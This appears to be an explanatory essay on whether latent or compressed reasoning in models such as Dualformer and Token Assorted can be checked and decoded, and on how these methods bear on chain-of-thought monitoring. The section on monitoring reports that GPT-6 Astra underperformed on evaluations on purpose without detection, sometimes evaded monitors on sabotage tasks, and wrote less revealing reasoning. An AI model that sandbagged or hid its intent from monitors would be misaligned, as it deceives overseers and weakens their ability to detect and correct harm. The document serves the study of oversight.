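### A printed search, checked by hand

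Su and colleagues print the full trace that Dualformer generated for a 15 × 15 maze, which has 47 create clauses and no close clauses. The start is at (9, 10) and the goal is at (3, 6). For each clause, a reader can check that the estimate is the Manhattan distance to the goal and that an earlier clause lists a neighbouring cell with a cost one lower. Here are six of the clauses.

| Clause | Columns + rows to the goal | Neighbour with a cost one lower |
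|---|---|---|
| create 9 10 c0 c10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | None (this is the start) |
| create 8 10 c1 c9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | (9, 10) at cost 0 |
| create 7 11 c3 c9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | (7, 10) at cost 2 |
| create 0 8 c11 c5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | (0, 9) at cost 10 |
| create 1 7 c13 c3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | (0, 7) and (1, 8), both at cost 12 |
| create 3 6 c16 c0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | (2, 6) at cost 15 |

All 47 clauses pass both checks.

Without close clauses, a reader also has to infer the order in which the search expanded the cells. Early in the trace, (8, 9) and (7, 10) are both on the frontier at cost 2, and the next four clauses create (7, 9), (7, 8), (6, 10) and (7, 11). If the search had expanded (7, 10) first, it would have listed that cell's three new neighbours, (7, 9), (6, 10) and (7, 11), one after another. Since (7, 8) comes between (7, 9) and (6, 10), the search must have expanded (8, 9) first, then (7, 9), then (7,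 10).

Elsewhere the reader can't recover the order. Cell (1, 7) borders both (0, 7) and (1, 8), which have the same cost and estimate, so the search could have reached it from either. Cell (7, 8) is a dead end, so expanding it adds nothing to the trace. A* would have to expand it before any cell with a higher sum of cost and estimate, but the reader can't confirm that Dualformer's search did.

There is at least one order in which a correct A* search would produce exactly these 47 clauses. The trace also contains enough to prove that the 16-move plan is as short as possible. It lists 24 cells whose cost and estimate add up to less than 16, and for each of these it lists every open neighbour at a cost no more than one higher. If there were a shorter route, every cell on it would have a sum below 16, so the trace would have to list each next cell until the goal appeared with a cost below 16.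 But the goal appears only once, with a cost of 16.

So deleting the close clauses hides some of the search order but leaves this proof intact. A program that can compare 24 cells with a list of walls could just as easily run A* itself, so the example matters more for tasks where no such program exists and a reader has only the model's trace.

### What each deletion takes away

| Form of trace | What a reader can check | What a reader cannot check |
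|---|---|---|
| Full A* trace | Costs, estimates, order of expansion, and that the plan is shortest | Whether the model used the search to find the plan |
| Bootstrapped trace | The clauses that are there | Whether the model considered positions that it did not list |
| No close clauses | Costs, estimates, and that the plan is shortest | Parts of the order |
| No close clauses or costs | That each cell is open and borders on an earlier one | The model's arithmetic |
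| As above, with 30% of the create clauses deleted | That each listed cell is open | Whether the search overlooked a shorter route |
| Bare plan | That every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal | Whether a shorter plan exists, without a new search |

If the trace lists every cell but omits the costs, a reader can still work out the costs by counting moves through the listed cells, and then repeat the proof above. But the reader has no costs from the model to check against the correct ones. Without costs, some clauses would also look like pointless repetitions. For example, the printed trace lists (5, 13) at cost 9 and again at cost 7 because the search found a shorter way to it.

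Deleting create clauses does more damage. A trace of 47 clauses would lose about 14. When an open neighbour is missing, the reader cannot tell whether the search never reached it or the model left it out, so the proof fails.

Bootstrapped traces raise the same doubt and are easier to misread. A reader can recognise a Dualformer trace without close clauses by its second clause. A bootstrapped trace still has close clauses and costs, so a reader can mistake it for a complete search. Using the rules of Sokoban, a checker could find positions that A* would have listed and the model omitted, but it could not determine why they are missing.

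Often a user needs only the plan. A reader can follow Dualformer's 17-position path for this maze in under a minute and check that each position is next to the previous one and that none is a wall. But the Manhattan distance from start to goal is only 10, so the plan alone doesn't show that 16 moves is the minimum.

### When the answer is a number

Some mathematical answers are easier to check than others. Token Assorted prints one answer that gives −3 and 2 as the values at which x² + x − 6 is zero. A reader can check them by substituting them into the expression, without knowing how the model found them. Another answer gives 105 as the number of ways to choose 2 items from 15, which a reader can check only by redoing the calculation or reading the model's. Someone with a new problem doesn't have the list of correct answers that benchmark graders use.

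A written solution also lets a reader find the step that led to a wrong answer. On the problem about Mark's $300 bike, Token Assorted's text model first subtracted correctly and got −$250. It then wrote that Mark cannot have a negative amount of money, added the price of the bike to his savings, and divided the resulting $350 by $10 a day. The answer alone, 35 days, might make a reader suspicious but would not show the mistake.

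In its answers to this question and the one about 15 items, the latent-code model writes all the calculations in the text after the codes, so the reader can check everything that matters.

Token Assorted replaces reasoning text with codes based on its position, regardless of content, and allows enough codes to cover a whole solution to a typical GSM8K problem. The small savings on GSM8K suggest that the models rarely replaced a whole solution. On harder problems, or with a rule that replaced more, a reader would have to rely on a translation of the codes.

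### Can the decoder translate the codes?

In their paper's social impact statement, Su, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns, but say their VQ-VAE's decoder can turn the codes back into human-readable text.

The decoder can produce text, but it is doubtful that the text could closely match what a code stands for. Each code has at most 10 bits to represent 16 tokens, so for any one question, a decoder that always picks its most probable output can produce at most 1,024 versions of a chunk. A three-digit number has 900 possible values, so specifying one takes 9.8 of the 10 bits and leaves almost nothing for the words around it. Two unrelated two-digit numbers have 8,100 possible combinations, far more than a code can distinguish. The codes for the Keys-Finding Maze have at most 9 bits, and specifying one cell on a 19 × 19 grid can take 8.5.

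The decoder makes up for some of this because it also receives a summary of the question, so the codes don't need to include details such as the bike's $300 price. This helps compression but makes the reasoning harder to check. The decoded text is a reconstruction of what a solution to this question would probably contain at that point, and a reader cannot tell which parts came from the codes and which the decoder filled in from the question. If the language model misread the price as $200 while writing its codes, the decoder could still write "$300", which would hide the mistake from the reader.

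The decoder also has no direct link to the language model, which learned the codes only from its training examples. On an unfamiliar problem, the model could use the codes differently than in those examples, and the decoder would still produce fluent text.

Su, Zhu and colleagues publish no evidence for their claim that the decoder mitigates the safety concern. They do not report how accurately it rebuilds a passage, and the examples in their appendices show codes as bare numbers, such as 888 and 744, with no decoded text beside them.

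This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could turn the codes for new solutions back into text and compare it with the original, then do the same with randomly chosen codes and the same questions. If the random codes gave text almost as accurate, most of the content would be coming from the question. A second test would use codes the language model wrote itself. These have no original text to compare with, so researchers would have to change the codes and see whether the answer changed as the decoded text implied.

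### Does the decoded reasoning affect the answer?

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this second test on another system with discrete codes, Chang and colleagues' image-based method. They replaced the codes with codes from other problems, constant codes or random codes, and also tried deleting them. They did the same with Render-of-Thought, a related method that uses continuous vectors.

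| Change | Accuracy with discrete codes | Accuracy with continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 43% |
| Taken from another problem | about 53% | 42% |
| Replaced with a constant | about 53% | 43% |
| Replaced with random ones | 52% | 1% |
| Deleted | 51% | 1% |

A decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the discrete codes, but the model answered almost as well without the codes. When the researchers kept the codes and hid the question at the answering stage, accuracy fell to 1%. A person reading the decoded text would therefore see plausible reasoning that had very little to do with the answer. The researchers could not decode any reasoning from the continuous vectors. The model needed something in the positions those vectors occupied, but vectors from the wrong problem worked just as well.

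The 51% score without codes is surprisingly high. In Chang and colleagues' own experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on answers scored 27.4% on GSM8K. If the two tests are comparable, training with codes taught the model to solve problems internally, much as training on searches improved Dualformer's fast mode.

Part of the explanation for this result is that Chang and colleagues trained their decoder behind a stop-gradient, so its training did not affect the language model. The decoder can therefore translate the codes whether or not the model uses them. Their later reinforcement learning does encourage readable codes, by rewarding them when a separate, frozen model answers correctly from the question and the decoded text. But that model might solve an easy problem from the question alone, and the reward does not require the main model to base its answer on the codes. Wei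 and colleagues tested the version before reinforcement learning, so the final version may behave differently.

Wei and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for faults in this one. Their method trains the latent vectors using a separate reader, which must find the answer without seeing the question, and a decoder that sees only the vectors. On a version of GSM8K, they report 63.8% accuracy, compared with 37.8% for Render-of-Thought with the same number of vectors. Showing the decoder only the vectors is a good rule regardless of the method's merits. Token Assorted's decoder would break that rule because it also sees the question.

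The result may not carry over to Token Assorted, where the model writes ordinary text between the codes and the answer. Nobody seems to have swapped its codes between problems. If the answers stayed the same after a swap, the codes would matter little and the visible text would be the part to check. If the answers changed, checking the reasoning would depend heavily on the decoder's accuracy.

Studies of continuous vectors have mixed results. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four systems that reason about images and found that each kept roughly the same accuracy when its latent vectors were replaced with at least one kind of uninformative substitute. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found that when a model does need its latent vectors, the expected reasoning can be decoded for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers. It also introduced a method for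 finding a verified written trace without knowing the expected one in advance. The method worked for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones, so it is least useful for finding out why a model made a mistake.

### Reading chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour

For mazes and word problems, an unreadable trace can at worst leave a wrong answer undetected. More capable models can take actions, and AI companies read their chains of thought for signs of harmful intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, argued that this monitoring is valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo notes in an article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It works only as long as models write revealing parts of their reasoning in a form that people can read.

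OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks.

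These findings are limited because they come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that it can evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is reassuring if the flags were based on the model's actions, but if they were based partly on its chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to a less revealing chain of thought. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

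A related worry concerns hidden computation, though it doesn't involve latent codes. Astra uses a looped transformer, according to Fortune (2026). Such a network runs its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can compute more without writing more. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies will take the technique further until people can no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called on Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

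FAIR's three papers are a small part of this trend. Their models solve puzzles and exam questions, and Token Assorted's main method hides only the start of a trace. The safety concern applies mainly to methods that replace the whole trace and to training that rewards short traces without checking what the model has left out.

### Readable text can mislead too

The main counterargument is that people may be giving up less than they think, because a readable chain of thought may not reflect the computation behind the answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists the "potential unfaithfulness" of written reasoning, along with its cost, as a reason researchers have turned to latent reasoning. It also cites work in which models given feedback on their reasoning steps learned to use a strategy without writing it down. Astra's chain of thought is also readable, but it became less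 useful to monitors because of what the model left out.

This is a good reason not to trust a chain of thought just because it makes sense, but less of a reason to replace text with codes. The experiments on Chang and colleagues' system show that moving reasoning into codes doesn't make it faithful. A reader who only wants to check an answer can use a valid written solution even if it isn't faithful, but can't use codes unless someone can translate them reliably.

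Text is also easier to test for faithfulness. Researchers delete, shuffle or edit the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In the answer about the bike, they could change "$250" to "$260" and see whether the model answers 26 days. They can swap one latent code for another just as easily, but without a reliable decoder they would not know what they had changed or which answer to expect.
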